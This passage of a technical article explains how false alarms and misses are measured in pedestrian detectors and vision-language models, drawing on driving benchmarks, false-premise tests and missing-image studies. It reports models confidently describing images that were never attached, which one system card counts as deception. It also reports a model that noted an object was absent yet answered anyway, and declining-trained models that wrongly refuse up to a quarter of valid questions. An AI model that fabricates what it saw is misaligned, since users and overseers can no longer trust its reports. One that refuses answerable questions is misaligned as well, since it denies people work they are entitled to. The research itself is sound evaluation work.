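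$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

For model C, with *H* = 90% and *F* = 2%, 10,000 images would give these results:

| Prevalence | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% | 94.0% | 50% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% | 97.2% | 90% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% | 97.9% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% | 98.0% | 99.9% |

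When half the test images contain the object, nearly all of C's reports are correct, but when only one image in 100 contains it, more than two thirds of C's reports are false alarms. C's accuracy is higher on the second test, though still lower than that of a model that never reports the object.

A perfect score on 200 negatives does not rule out low precision when the object is rare. If the true false-alarm rate were at the upper limit of 1.5%, a model with a hit rate of 90% would have a precision of only 38% at a prevalence of 1%. Reaching 90% precision at that prevalence would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% or lower, and establishing that rate would take about 3,000 independent negatives without an error.

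Some test writers might therefore prefer to use the prevalence found in practice. Precision measured on such a test applies directly, and the negatives are as hard as those the system will encounter. But the test needs many images when the object is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, a test writer has to collect 50,000 images to get 500 positives, and nearly all the labelling work is on images without the object. A test with equal numbers of positives and negatives measures both rates with far fewer images, and test writers can then use the formula to calculate precision at any prevalence.

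That calculation is valid only if the two rates are the same in deployment as in the test, which is unlikely if the negatives are all hard ones or all empty simulated roads. The best way to predict performance in deployment is to collect positives deliberately and draw negatives at random from the actual system's recordings, using enough negatives to give the required precision. DTPQA's 200 real negatives are too few for a system that runs all day.

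### False positives per image

The formulas so far assume that the negatives can be counted. A detector that searches a whole image for pedestrians may draw any number of boxes, and every possible box without a pedestrian is in a sense a negative sample. The number of such boxes depends on how finely the detector searches. If it examines 100,000 windows per image, even a false-alarm rate of 0.001% per window produces an average of one false box per image. *Exploring Human Vision Driven Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2015) therefore evaluates detectors on full images instead of separate windows, which it describes as a natural measure of a whole system's error.

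The usual measure is false positives per image (FPPI), the number of predicted boxes that match no labelled pedestrian divided by the number of images. A predicted box matches a labelled one if their overlap is more than half of the total area they cover together. Researchers plot FPPI against the miss rate, the share of labelled pedestrians without a matching box, as the confidence threshold varies. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) treats 0.1 FPPI as a reasonable level for a real system. At ten images a second, that is one false box per second, so such a system would need later stages to filter them.

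To get a single score, researchers take the miss rate at nine levels of FPPI, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, and calculate the log-average miss rate:

$$\text{LAMR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\ln \text{MR}(f_i)\right)$$

where MR(*f*ᵢ) is the miss rate when the detector gives *f*ᵢ false positives per image.

Unlike the false-alarm rate in the yes/no tests, FPPI can exceed 1 and also counts errors on images that contain pedestrians. If false boxes fell independently and equally often on every image, an FPPI of 0.1 would mean that 9.5% of images had at least one false box. In practice, false boxes probably cluster on difficult images, so the share would be smaller. FPPI also counts a second box around an already detected pedestrian as a false positive, although that box doesn't report an absent person.

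Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, separate these cases. They set aside false boxes that are centred on a real pedestrian but are the wrong size, or that partly overlap one. They call the rest ghost detections, which correspond most closely to false alarms on negative samples. They trained 44 detectors and chose the confidence threshold at which each missed the fewest clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, the stopping distance they calculated for a car at 30 km/h. Seven of the detectors missed at least one such pedestrian even at a threshold of 0.01. At the chosen thresholds, the best of the 44 produced 0.48 ghost detections per image, or nearly five a second at ten images a second.

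That detector belonged to the group with the worst average LAMR on the standard test (11.6%, against 9.1% for the best group). LAMR averages over a wide range of thresholds. Feifel and colleagues found that the detectors' curves differed most at the ends of that range, including the end where a detector finds almost everyone nearby. A developer who chose by LAMR would have rejected the detector with the fewest ghosts at the threshold that matters most for safety.

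## A driving benchmark with absent pedestrians

DTPQA, the source of several earlier examples, asks questions about traffic scenes that most people can answer at a glance. Theodoridis and colleagues released it in October 2025. About half of its 19,149 items use images from CARLA, a driving simulator, and the rest use photographs from nuScenes.

| Question about | Simulated items | Real items | Negative samples |
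|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of people | 1,260 | 2,581 | Yes |
| Number of people | 4,500 | 3,599 | Yes |
| Direction a person is walking | 1,080 | 1,432 | No |
| Where a person is standing | – | 2,169 | No |
| Which blinker on a truck is on | 1,620 | – | No |
| Colour of a traffic light | 658 | – | No |
| Type of traffic sign | 250 | – | No |

In the positive samples, the object is about 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 metres from the camera. People in the real photographs were not at exactly these distances, so Theodoridis and colleagues assigned each photograph to the nearest group and left out anyone more than 55 metres away. They also checked every simulated image and removed those in which the pedestrian had failed to appear or was out of view on a downhill stretch.

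Theodoridis and colleagues tested nine VLMs with fewer than 4 billion parameters, because a car's computer cannot hold much more. The Jetson AGX Orin, a computer made for vehicles, has 64 GB of memory. For comparison, they also tested the larger InternVL3-78B, whose parameters alone take up about 156 GB. The prompt listed the possible answers and usually told the model to reply with a single word. Every model gave its most likely answer, so random sampling cannot explain any of the errors.

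Averaged over all questions, the best small models scored 59.4%, InternVL3-78B 66.1% and people 84.7%. Several small models recognised traffic signs about as well as people did. But no model, including the largest, did much better than guessing when asked whether a person in a real photograph was walking left or right.

### Few false alarms and many misses

None of the nine small models gave a false alarm on the presence question in simulation. On real photographs, their false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 4.5%. Human respondents had a higher rate, 13.0%, probably because some pedestrians in the photographs were unlabelled. The models made slightly more errors on negative samples when answering the counting question, up to 2.8% in simulation and 9.0% on real photographs.

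The matching hit rates are harder to find, because the main table gives one accuracy figure per question, averaged over the distance groups. Theodoridis and colleagues do not state whether the negative samples count as a seventh group, but the human results indicate that they do. Each of the 23 participants answered one item per group, so there would be 161 answers with the negatives and 138 without them. Their accuracy on the simulated counting question was 81.4%, which matches 131 correct answers out of 161 but no whole number out of 138. Their 74.5% on the real counting question is also possible only with 161 answers.

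If the models' averages work the same way, then a model's accuracy *A* on the presence question combines six hit rates and one share of correct rejections. With *H* for the average hit rate over the six distances,

$$A = \frac{6H + (1-F)}{7} \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{7A - (1-F)}{6}$$

Qwen2.5-VL-3B was 17.3% accurate on the simulated images and 22.9% accurate on the real ones, with no false alarms on either. Its hit rates were therefore about 4% and 10%.

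| Model | Hit rate, simulated | Hit rate, real | False-alarm rate, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 55% | 35% | 0% |
| SAIL-VL-2B | 34% | 38% | 0% |
| Aquila-VL-2B | 33% | 44% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 46% | 48% | 0.5% |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 45% | 57% | 1.5% |
| Ovis2-1B | 23% | 57% | 2.0% |
| Ovis2-2B | 67% | 66% | 4.0% |
| InternVL2.5-2B-MPO | 66% | 64% | 4.5% |

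On the real photographs, the three models with no false alarms missed the most people, and the two with the most false alarms missed the fewest. Different thresholds for answering "Yes" would produce this pattern. Eight of the nine models have a *d′* between about 2.0 and 2.5, so they differ less in discriminability than in response bias. The ninth, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, has a *d′* of about 1.5. Unlabelled pedestrians may also contribute. The differences in false alarms are small in absolute terms, since 4.5% of 200 photographs is only nine.

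Theodoridis and colleagues do not report InternVL3-78B's results on the negative samples. Its accuracy was 85.9% in simulation and 71.2% on real photographs, which implies hit rates of at least 84% and 66%, respectively. It therefore found many more of the simulated pedestrians than any small model did, but it is uncertain whether it also found more in real photographs, where Ovis2-2B was nearly as accurate, at 70.7%.

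### What a correct "No" means here

Theodoridis and colleagues say the results on the negative samples suggest that all the models have a low rate of visual hallucinations. That is a fair description for these images. With the original wording, the small models rarely reported people on streets labelled as empty.

But models that answer "No" whenever they can't make anyone out would get the same results, because the answer that misses a distant pedestrian is correct for an empty street. Theodoridis and colleagues report that accuracy falls below the level of guessing at longer distances, and they explain this by models failing to detect the person and defaulting to "No" or "Zero".

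The two readings predict the same answer on an empty street, so the negative samples cannot show which is correct. A harder set, such as one with statues or posters of people, might show this.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B was unusual in doing much better at counting people than at reporting their presence. It had the highest counting accuracy of any small model, 61.0% in simulation and 52.8% on real photographs. With the negatives removed as before, it gave the exact number for about 55% of the simulated groups of pedestrians and 46% of the real ones. The counting images often show several people, who are easier to notice than one, but that can hardly explain a hit rate of 4% on the simulated presence question.

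The counting and presence questions use the same 200 real photographs as negatives. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "No" to the presence question on all 200 but counted at least one person in 18 of them. Its perfect score on presence is therefore partly due to how it responds to that type of question. Theodoridis and colleagues call such behaviour erratic and unpredictable.

In a follow-up study, *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested whether models internally represent the presence of a pedestrian. They used CARLA to make sets of images that differ only in whether a pedestrian is there, with 500 images of each kind at every distance, and did the same with a traffic barrel. The models were newer and had fewer than 4 billion parameters. They included Ovis2.5-2B, InternVL3.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B.

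They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes at every layer while processing an image. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers, to distinguish images with the pedestrian from images without. They trained it on some of CARLA's towns and tested it on another. If the probe succeeds, the activations encode whether the pedestrian is present in a form that later layers can easily use.

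At 5 to 20 metres, the probes were nearly perfect from the middle-to-late layers of the vision encoder, the part that processes the image, but they did worse at 30 to 50 metres. A pedestrian 30 metres away fills a box of only 49 by 92 pixels in a 1920 by 1080 image. The layers that process the question together with the image recovered only some of the lost information. Probes trained on simulated pedestrians at 5 metres also worked very well on DTPQA's real photographs at that distance.

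The 2026 study calls a wrong answer a perceptual failure if the probe can't find the information either, and a cognitive failure if it can. A "No" about a pedestrian 50 metres away could easily be a perceptual failure, which would fit the default to "No". A "No" about one 5 metres away is more likely to be a cognitive failure. The study used different models from the nine in the original test, so its results suggest an explanation for the earlier misses but don't confirm it.

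### The same images with other wordings

Theodoridis and colleagues also tested three rewordings of each question, keeping the images and labels the same. One replaced the subject with a synonym ("people" became "humans"), one replaced the verb, and one rephrased the whole question. The table shows the false-alarm rates on real photographs for the largest changes.

| Model | Original question | Reworded question | Original rate | New rate |
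|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | How many people are in the image? | How many people can you count in the image? | 9.0% | 52.0% |
| InternVL2.5-2B-MPO | Are there any people in the image? | Do you see any humans present in the image? | 4.5% | 47.5% |
| InternVL2.5-2B | Are there any people in the image? | Do you see any humans present in the image? | 1.5% | 18.5% |
| Ovis2-1B | How many people are in the image? | How many humans are in the image? | 4.0% | 12.5% |

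InternVL2.5-2B-MPO thus went from false alarms on nine of the 200 photographs to 95. The photographs were the same, so its original 4.5% cannot depend only on how well it perceives empty streets. Such jumps were rare, however. Of the 54 results on the real negatives (nine models, two questions, three rewordings of each), only the four in the table are above 10%.

Overall accuracy does not show most of this. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on the real counting question changed by 1.5 percentage points when its false-alarm rate rose by 43. The model answered "Zero" much less often, so it got many more of the negatives wrong but did better on photographs that did contain people. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that when people are present, a model guessing among four numbers is right a quarter of the time, while one guessing among the three left after dropping "Zero" is right a third of the time.

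For InternVL2.5-2B-MPO, the overall score may even have improved. Its accuracy changed by 11.8 points. The table doesn't show the direction of the changes, but Theodoridis and colleagues write that this rewording mostly raised accuracy. If it did so here, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 80.1%, and the hit rate from 64% to about 85%. Balanced accuracy would still have fallen, from about 80% to 69%. The published score could rise despite this because negatives count for only a seventh of it.

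The simulated presence question had the opposite problem. None of the nine models gave a false alarm with any of the four wordings, in 6,480 answers, but hit rates changed a great deal. Rephrasing the whole question lowered DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's hit rate from 46% to about 7%. Replacing "crossing the road" with "traversing the road" raised Ovis2-1B's from 23% to about 54%. A model could therefore score perfectly on these negatives whether it found very few pedestrians or more than half of them.

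Part of the effect may come from the word "crossing". A model could detect a pedestrian at the roadside and still answer "No" because it does not classify that person as crossing. The real presence question avoids this ambiguity because it is only about whether anyone is in the image.

Larger size reduced the sensitivity to wording but did not remove it. Across all questions, rewording changed InternVL3-78B's accuracy by 1.3 points on average, compared with 1.9 to 5.0 points for the small models. Its largest change was 8.4 points, on the simulated presence question. Theodoridis and colleagues tried only three rewordings and did not vary the rest of the prompt, so they regard the patterns as indicative. Still, the changes are large enough that a false-alarm rate from a single wording cannot support a claim about how safe a model is. The developer of a driving system would need to test the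 exact prompt the system will use and measure both error rates with it.

### Invented and overlooked road users

DTPQA's multiple-choice format limits what a model can report. *BetterCheck*, by Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), uses written descriptions instead. They took 500 front-camera images from 20 scenes in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of US driving recordings. They asked GPT-4o, LLaVA and MiniCPM-V to list the visible objects in short sentences such as "There are cars", and repeated this three times for every image.

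People then compared each sentence with the image. They also compared the sentences with Waymo's labels to find vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs that the model had left out.

| Model | Correct sentences | Captions with no incorrect sentence | Recall against Waymo's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 97.1% | 78.0% |
| MiniCPM-V | 94.8% | 88% | 25.6% |
| LLaVA | 85.6% | 71.9% | 56.4% |

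GPT-4o rarely reported absent objects but missed more than a fifth of the objects Waymo's annotators had labelled. LLaVA often described fire hydrants and parking meters that were not there. MiniCPM-V's low recall is hard to interpret because Mahawatta Dona and colleagues write that the model did not seem to miss anything. They also discarded sentences longer than 50 characters, which MiniCPM-V often produced, and many of its correct mentions may have been in them.

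All three models have a false-positive rate of 0% against Waymo's labels, but this gives little information about how often they invented road users. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues explain the rate by saying that Waymo's manual annotations are well made, so a model could not find a pedestrian, vehicle or cyclist that the annotators had missed. But a model could still report a pedestrian who wasn't there, and complete labels would make that error easy to identify. The 0% also covers only the kinds of object that Waymo labels, so it leaves out the hydrants and parking meters that LLaVA reported.

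BetterCheck also describes a method, of the same name, for catching such errors. The model receives each of its sentences along with its other descriptions of the same image, and judges whether those descriptions support the sentence. GPT-4o accepted 91.4% of its correct sentences but also 59.1% of its incorrect ones. LLaVA accepted 88.8% and 74.9%, respectively. The models probably accept so many incorrect sentences because a model that invents a parking meter in one description often invents it again in another, so the descriptions agree. The figures for MiniCPM-V are the same as those from its comparison with Waymo's labels, so they are probably a copying error.

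### Driving tests from 2026

Some members of the same group later relabelled 1,000 daytime nuScenes photographs by hand, citing reports of errors in existing annotations (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*). They asked three VLMs to list every car, bus, truck, bicycle, motorcycle, pedestrian and traffic light, repeating each name as often as the object appeared.

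| Model | Invented objects | Overlooked objects | Images with a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 1,418 | 2,862 | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 2,123 | 22.9% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 252 | 1,591 | 28.7% |

All three models missed more objects than they falsely reported. GPT-4o missed almost 14 for every one it falsely reported. GPT-4.5-preview missed about 530 fewer than GPT-4o but falsely reported about 100 more. The prompt may have increased omissions, because it included an instruction to leave out anything that wasn't clearly visible.

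The count of invented objects includes more than reports of absent objects. The scoring program compared the two lists item by item, so a third car counts as invented if the street has only two. A red light reported as green counts as one invented and one overlooked object. The rules also excluded people on sidewalks, so a model could get an error for reporting someone who was there. Since the test has no separate set of negative samples, these totals cannot give a false-alarm rate.

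Two other benchmarks also use error rates that differ from a false-alarm rate. *RoadscapesQA* (2026), a set of questions about Indian roads, treats wrong "yes" answers and counts that are too high as hallucinations, and divides their number by the total number of samples. If half the questions in a yes/no test concerned objects that were present, a model with a false-alarm rate of 10% would have a hallucination rate of 5%. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) calculates the share of the kinds of object mentioned by the model that are absent from each image, then averages it over the images. It measures misses separately, as the share of images in which the model leaves out at least one safety-critical kind of object, such as a cyclist.

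Errors of both kinds also appear in driving models. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write out their reasoning and then steer a simulated car in CARLA. Three large language models compared each piece of reasoning with a record of the scene and decided by majority vote whether it mentioned something absent. In scenes with a pedestrian, the model ORION invented objects at a rate of 60% to 72%, even without counting a phantom car it was known to report. The range was 3% to 21% for two versions of another model, Alpamayo.

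ORION also missed many pedestrians who were there. When a pedestrian stood in the car's lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, ORION reported that person 25% of the time, compared with about 75% for both versions of Alpamayo. A lower threshold for reporting objects would explain why ORION reported absent pedestrians but not why it missed real ones, so it seems to be worse at recognizing what is in the scene.

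Nguyen and colleagues also ran the newer version of Alpamayo on a suburban route with no traffic, which works like a long series of negative samples. The model got stuck in all four trials while its reasoning mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, the model completed the route every time. Alpamayo's developers had trained it on real recordings, so the simulator's unfamiliar images may have caused many of these false alarms.

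## Questions that take the absent object for granted

Suppose a photograph shows a man in a park holding a stick, with no dog. The correct answer to "Is there a dog?" is "No", which a model can also give by default, as the small VLMs tested on DTPQA may have done. But that default doesn't help with "What is the dog holding?" The correct response is to reject the question by saying "There is no dog", but a model could easily answer "A stick" because the photograph shows one.

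A model can go wrong here in two ways. It may never check for the dog, since nobody asked whether there was one, or it may detect that there is no dog and still give an answer because the question calls for one.

### NOPE

In *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023) surveyed existing collections of questions about images and found that only about 0.4% of the questions had an answer such as "none" or "nobody". They generated 29,500 more such questions from captioned photographs in OpenImages. Given a caption and the image's object labels, ChatGPT listed objects that the caption did not mention. A program put each object into a human-written question template, and ChatGPT paraphrased the result. Three annotators judged about 92% of 150 sampled questions valid. When ChatGPT wrote the whole question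 in one step, only about half were valid, and some asked about objects that were in the caption.

The test set has 17,983 questions about absent objects, including some from older collections, and 18,150 answerable ones. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Answerable questions, exact match | Absent objects, exact match | Absent objects, any negative word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIT | 41.0% | 9.5% | 17.9% |
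| InstructBLIP | 40.6% | 8.0% | 17.7% |
| PromptCap | 32.7% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| OFA | 29.4% | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| ALBEF | 16.3% | 5.0% | 8.2% |
| OpenFlamingo | 14.3% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

All ten models scored below 10% by exact match, which accepts only the recorded answer, so "none" is wrong if the recorded answer is "nowhere". Accepting any of eight negative words roughly doubled the scores of the two best models. Lovenia and colleagues acknowledge that even then, "There is no spoon in the picture" gets no credit as an answer to "Where is the spoon in the picture?"

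Nobody counted how many correct rejections took that form. They were probably rare among models fine-tuned on visual questions, which tend to reply in a word or two. OpenFlamingo may have lost more. On answerable questions it scored 24.3 on METEOR, which gives credit for individual matching words, but 14.3% by exact match, so its answers probably often contained the right word along with others.

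The fine-tuned models did worst on questions about an absent object's colour or location, and on questions like "What is the object beside…?" They did better on "How many…?" and "Who…?" Lovenia and colleagues suggest this is because the answers to these two types in the training data fall in a narrow range, mostly small numbers and words like "man". Another, simpler reason is that "How many dogs are there?" does not assume there is a dog, and "zero" is an ordinary answer, whereas no single word properly answers "What colour is the dog?" Exact matching may therefore have penalised the lowest-scoring question types most.

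GIT correctly answered 34.9% of the absent-object questions from older collections but only 4.0% of the newly generated ones. Lovenia and colleagues attribute such gaps to the more varied wording of the new questions. Another possibility is that the fine-tuned models had learned during training to answer questions like the older ones.

### Look-alikes and false premises together

The models in NOPE are long out of date, but current ones still fail on false premises when the absent object resembles something in the image. PVFH-Bench asks, for example, about an absent magazine when the image shows a newspaper. Wang and colleagues had a VLM, Qwen3.5-Plus, choose the benchmark's 258 pairs of objects. For each pair, they asked three questions about the pair and one spatial question about an ordinary absent object, for a total of 1,032 questions. The table gives one photograph's questions as examples.

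| Question | Correct response | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.4% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 77.8% |
| A spatial question about an ordinary absent object, such as a television | There is no television | 72.8% |
| Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half? | There is no magazine | 43.5% |

The spatial questions came from eight templates, such as left or right, above or below, and nearer or farther. Another language model, Qwen3.5-Flash, judged the answers. The next table gives each model's accuracy on the three kinds of question about absent objects.

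| Model | Look-alike, "Is it in the image?" | Ordinary object, spatial question | Look-alike, spatial question | Look-alike, spatial question, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.8% | 93.8% | 74.8% | 36.8% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 82.6% | 82.9% | 68.6% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.0% | 88.4% | 58.1% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.6% | 81.4% | 58.1% | 40.3% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 82.2% | 86.0% | 51.2% | – |
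| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 76.4% | 86.4% | 46.9% | – |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | 79.5% | 76.7% | 45.0% | 27.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.1% | 60.1% | 28.3% | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.6% | 44.2% | 19.0% | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8% | 19.4% | 1.9% | – |

Every model except the Gemma models rejected an ordinary false premise at least three quarters of the time. Most of the errors came from questions that combined a false premise with a look-alike. Accuracy fell by 5 points for Qwen3.5-Plus and by 61 points for Gemma-3-4B between the first and third columns of figures.

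Models did worse on spatial questions about look-alikes when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. For the five models tested both ways, average accuracy on these questions fell from 60.9% to 40.2%. Their accuracy on whether the look-alike was in the image rose slightly, from 79.3% to 81.2%, so more reasoning did not generally impair their recognition of objects. Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning in the two Seed models and found no level that consistently helped.

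They attribute the errors to the premise, which fixes the model on the absent object, so that it then uses the real one as evidence for it. They compare this to Elizabeth Loftus's 1975 finding that people asked a question presupposing an object were more likely to report later that they had seen it. In its reasoning on the newspaper example, Qwen3.5-Plus described "a newspaper or a large magazine", located it, and concluded that the magazine was in the lower half. In more than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on these questions, the same model had correctly answered "No" when asked directly whether the absent object was there. A language model classified the reasoning in those cases, and the most common pattern it found was using the real object as evidence for the absent one.

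The same model reasoned differently about another photograph. Asked whether a license plate was to the left or right of a street sign, it wrote that there was no license plate but that it had to answer the question, then treated another sign as the plate and chose "right". Better perception would not have prevented this error, because the model had already identified the plate as absent.

Wang and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of the image as it writes. Across 50 pairs of questions, the average weight on the real object during the answer was 17.4% higher for the spatial question than for the direct one. This is weak support, because the standard deviations were about ten times as large as the difference.

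### When the image is missing

If nobody attaches an image, every question about "the image" has a false premise. OpenAI tested its models on such questions for the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 by removing all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. The earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated the test in December for two later models. It counts an attempt to answer as deception, a category that includes responses that misrepresent what the model did.

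| Output instructions | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI explains that some prompts had strict instructions, such as "Only output an integer", that left no room to report a missing image, and that GPT-5.2 prioritized following them. This accounts for about 35 points of GPT-5.2's rate. But even with lenient instructions, its rate was 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's, so the output format is only part of the explanation. GPT-5's 9% is hard to compare with these figures because OpenAI does not report GPT-5's rate under the same two sets of instructions.

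OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a check for deceptive behaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.2, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply. This sample is closer to everyday use, but images are missing only as often as users forget to attach them.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to models without any images. One question in the test, called Phantom-0, was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They call a confident description of a nonexistent image a mirage. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the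 tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

Instructing models to base statements "on the visual evidence in the data" raised most models' mirage rates to 90–100%. Developers commonly use such instructions to improve accuracy when there is an image. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' consumer apps than through their programming interfaces, but writing "Number of attachments: 1" in the prompt removed most of that difference.

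Accuracy does not reveal the problem, since models can often answer correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with images and 43.8% without. Asadi and colleagues divide the second figure by the first to get a "mirage score", here 71%. The score is not corrected for guessing. Each question has five options, so random guessing without the images would give a mirage score of about 33%.

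GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works differently when it answers as if there were an image. But the changed prompt also included a request for reasons, which may account for part of the drop.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to training. If *A* is the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image, the best model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best model that uses it by

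$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty and *I* is the information the image adds once the question is known. Take a yes/no question that the image always settles. If the wording alone makes "yes" 90% likely, ignoring the image costs 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if the two answers are equally likely. The penalty is small when the text gives the answer away. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing in training teaches a model to decline.

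They tested ten VLMs on 1,000 questions, pairing each question in turn with its own image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. Before extra training, mirage rates on the black and wrong images ranged from 45.0% to 88.2%. After training that included examples of declining to answer when shown such images, the rates ranged from 2.9% to 18.1%. Most of the remaining mirages occurred on wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's scan. A version of the training that rewarded the model only for using the right image left mirage rates near their original level. The lack of examples of declining is therefore the better supported half of the explanation.

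### What counts as a rejection

The same answer can be right under one scoring rule and wrong under another. The table applies two rules to invented answers to "Where is the magazine?", with "nowhere" as the recorded answer.

| Answer | NOPE's exact match | PVFH-Bench's instructions to its judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Right | Right |
| There is no magazine | Wrong | Right |
| No | Wrong | Wrong |
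| In the lower half | Wrong | Wrong |
| There is no magazine, but the newspaper is in the lower half | Wrong | Depends on the judge |

Seed-2.0-Lite often gave the last kind of answer, rejecting the object and then saying where a visible substitute was, or where the absent object would have been. Because of these answers, its accuracy on spatial questions about look-alikes fell from 68.6% to 54.3% when Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini rejudge the answers of the ten models without reasoning, and it dropped from second place to fourth. An answer that corrects the user and locates the newspaper is arguably the most helpful one, so a test writer should decide in advance how to score it.

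The overall pattern was the same under both judges. Replacing an ordinary absent object with a look-alike lowered average accuracy by 29 points under the first judge and 28 under the second. A person who marked 50 of the answers about look-alikes without seeing the first judge's marks agreed with that judge on 46. Errors at that rate cannot explain such large drops, but they could easily reorder models a few points apart. The second judge did not mark the runs with reasoning, so the evidence for the large effect of reasoning comes from only one judge.

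In the Phantom-0 test, GPT-5 received only the model's response and checked whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Every other response counted as a mirage, even an empty reply or a general answer that described no image. A hesitant description of an invented fracture would not count. Ahmed and colleagues gave their judge the question and a caption of the image the model had received, so a response that correctly described the wrong image was not a mirage. People also find these cases difficult to judge. Two annotators disagreed on 13 of 140 responses to black images and on 46 of 140 responses to wrong images of the same kind.

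A test made up only of false premises cannot detect a model that rejects everything, no matter how good the judge is, just as negative samples alone cannot detect one that always says "no". A model that always replied "I can't see an image" would get a perfect score on Phantom-0 and on OpenAI's test. On PVFH-Bench, a model that always replied that the object was absent would score 75% overall, higher than six of the 15 published results, though its score of zero on present objects would reveal the problem. But PVFH-Bench would not detect a model that handled the existence questions normally and rejected every spatial question, because it has no spatial questions about present objects alone. Asking whether the newspaper is in the upper or lower half of the image would detect such a model.

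NOPE's answerable questions and the correctly matched images used by Ahmed and colleagues provide such a check. Four runs of the same recipe for training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline produced models that wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of questions shown with the right image. If 10 of 1,000 questions arrived with a missing or wrong image, the worst of these models would refuse about 248 of the other 990 while preventing at most 10 mirages.

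## Detectors asked to locate something that is not there

A VLM can reply that an object is absent, but a detector outputs only boxes. If someone asks it for a "stone gray railing" and the image has no railing, the only correct output is no box.

*EdiVal-Agent* (2025) is a system that uses detectors to check whether an image editor has followed its instructions. After an editor replaced a stone railing with a wooden fence, Grounding DINO, a widely used open-vocabulary detector, drew overlapping boxes for both the railing and the fence, so the system marked a successful edit as a failure. Replacing Grounding DINO with GLIP produced even more false boxes, and OWL-ViT avoided them only because it found none of the requested objects, present or absent.

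### From a phrase to scored boxes

SAM 3 is an open-vocabulary detector that Meta released in November 2025. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe how it processes a phrase such as "frying pan":

1. One network converts the image into a grid of features, which are numbers describing each part of it. Another network converts the phrase.
2. A third network combines the two, so that the features of each part of the image now depend on the phrase.
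3. A decoder with 200 slots proposes 200 boxes and gives each a score from 0 to 1 for how well its content matches the phrase. SAM 3 also outlines each object with a mask, the set of pixels that belong to it.
4. The program discards every box that scores below 0.5.

The decoder proposes 200 boxes for every phrase, so the output is empty only if all 200 scores fall below the threshold. A small error rate per box can therefore cause false alarms on many images, as it does for detectors that search window by window.

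### What average precision leaves out

The standard score for detectors is average precision (AP). For each kind of object, a program collects the boxes from all test images and sorts them by confidence. It then goes down the list and calculates precision *P* and recall *R* after each box:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

A correct box raises recall and adds to the score, but it adds less if many false boxes rank above it. On MSCOCO, researchers average the score over 80 object categories and ten overlap thresholds for a correct box, from loose to nearly exact.

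Only the order of the boxes matters. The table shows two invented detectors on ten street scenes, four of which contain a fire hydrant.

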